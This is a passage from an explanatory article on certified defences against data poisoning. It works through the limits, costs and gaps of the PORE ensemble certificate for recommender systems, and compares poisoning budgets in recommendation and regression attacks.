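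Jia and colleagues tested PORE on the film data with 943 users and on a larger set with 6,040, using subsets of 200 and 500 users and lists of ten films. Their theorem limits what these settings can certify. With ten fake users among the 943 real ones, only about 9.5% of the subsets that contain a given user are free of fake ones. Suppose every clean subset votes for film A. The attacker controls the other 90.5% of the votes but must put ten films ahead of A to push it off the list. That leaves 9.05% for each, so A stays on the list. With 11 fake users, A has 7.5% of the votes and each rival can have 9.25%, so A is no longer guaranteed a place.

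PORE can therefore certify against at most ten fake users on the smaller data set and, by the same calculation, 27 on the larger one. Both figures assume perfect agreement among the clean subsets. If only 30% of them chose film A and its ten closest rivals shared 40%, PORE could certify A against at most five fake users on the smaller set.

Without an attack, PORE recommends about as well as a single model. The table shows the share of the ten recommended films that the user had rated in the held-out data.

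| Data set | Base recommender | Single model | PORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 943 users | Item-based | 33.1% | 33.3% |
| 943 users | Bayesian Personalized Ranking | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| 6,040 users | Item-based | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| 6,040 users | Bayesian Personalized Ranking | 32.4% | 36.3% |

These results come from larger subsets of 300 and 1,000 users, which lower the ceilings to 6 and 13 fake users. Jia and colleagues report that quality without an attack barely depends on subset size, so the smaller subsets would probably perform about as well.

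PORE's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. It cannot train a model on every possible subset, so it samples 100,000 of them and estimates the votes, with at most a 0.1% chance that any user's certificate is wrong. If training time is proportional to the number of users, this takes about 21,000 times as much computation as training one model on all of the smaller data set. The models can be trained in parallel, and far fewer are enough for good recommendations, though the certificates are then weaker. On a set of ten million ratings, Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 models.

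PORE's certificate also starts from a clean ratings table. A platform that already has fake users would need a clean sample to use it, whereas the owner of a median ensemble would not need one.

A more serious gap is that PORE doesn't limit how many people see the target item, although most published attacks on recommenders aim to promote an item. It guarantees only that some good items stay on the list. At the default settings on the smaller data set, it can certify at most eight of the ten places against even one fake user, which leaves two open to a promoted film. Jia and colleagues describe a limit on the target's exposure as future work.

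They also suggest strengthening the certificates by using knowledge of the base recommender and by limiting how many items a fake user can rate. The current proof allows each fake user to rate all 1,682 films, while those in Fang and colleagues' attack rated 11 each. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) shows that when a defence only takes random subsamples of distinct records, the standard bound on how far an attack can shift those samples is already exact, so better mathematics alone may not help much.

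Researchers have also certified models that work on graphs. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) deals with attackers who inject nodes into a graph, which is how a fake user enters a graph-based recommender.

### Certified amounts and attack budgets

Fang and colleagues' attacks on the smaller film data set used five to 47 fake users, so PORE's ceiling of ten covers only the smaller attacks. *Toward Robust Recommendation via Real-time Vicinal Defense* (2023) assumes about 3% fake users, on the grounds that larger numbers are hard to inject and easy to detect. That would be 28 accounts on the smaller data set and 181 on the larger, well above PORE's ceiling for each. The smallest attacks by Mao and colleagues used 0.05% fake users, which is at most about three accounts among 6,040 users. That is within the ceiling of 27, but PORE's guarantee doesn't limit the attack's success because the attack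 promotes an item.

Regression certificates cover a similar part of the range. Müller and colleagues added 2% to 10% false records and Jagielski and colleagues added 4% to 20%, while the stealthy attacks reached 45%. The nearest-neighbour certificate at 4% covers the low end, but only for fewer than a third of the Ames houses. No method that predicts from a majority of the records could certify anything once false records outnumber clean ones.

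The certificates are most useful against very small attacks. A single false record can plant a backdoor in a ridge regression, but in a median ensemble whose models are trained on separate parts of the data, it changes one model and moves the median by at most one place in the ranked predictions. If the models agree closely, the ensemble's prediction barely changes. This protection covers insertions and requires neither the retraining check nor an estimate of how much poison the data contain.
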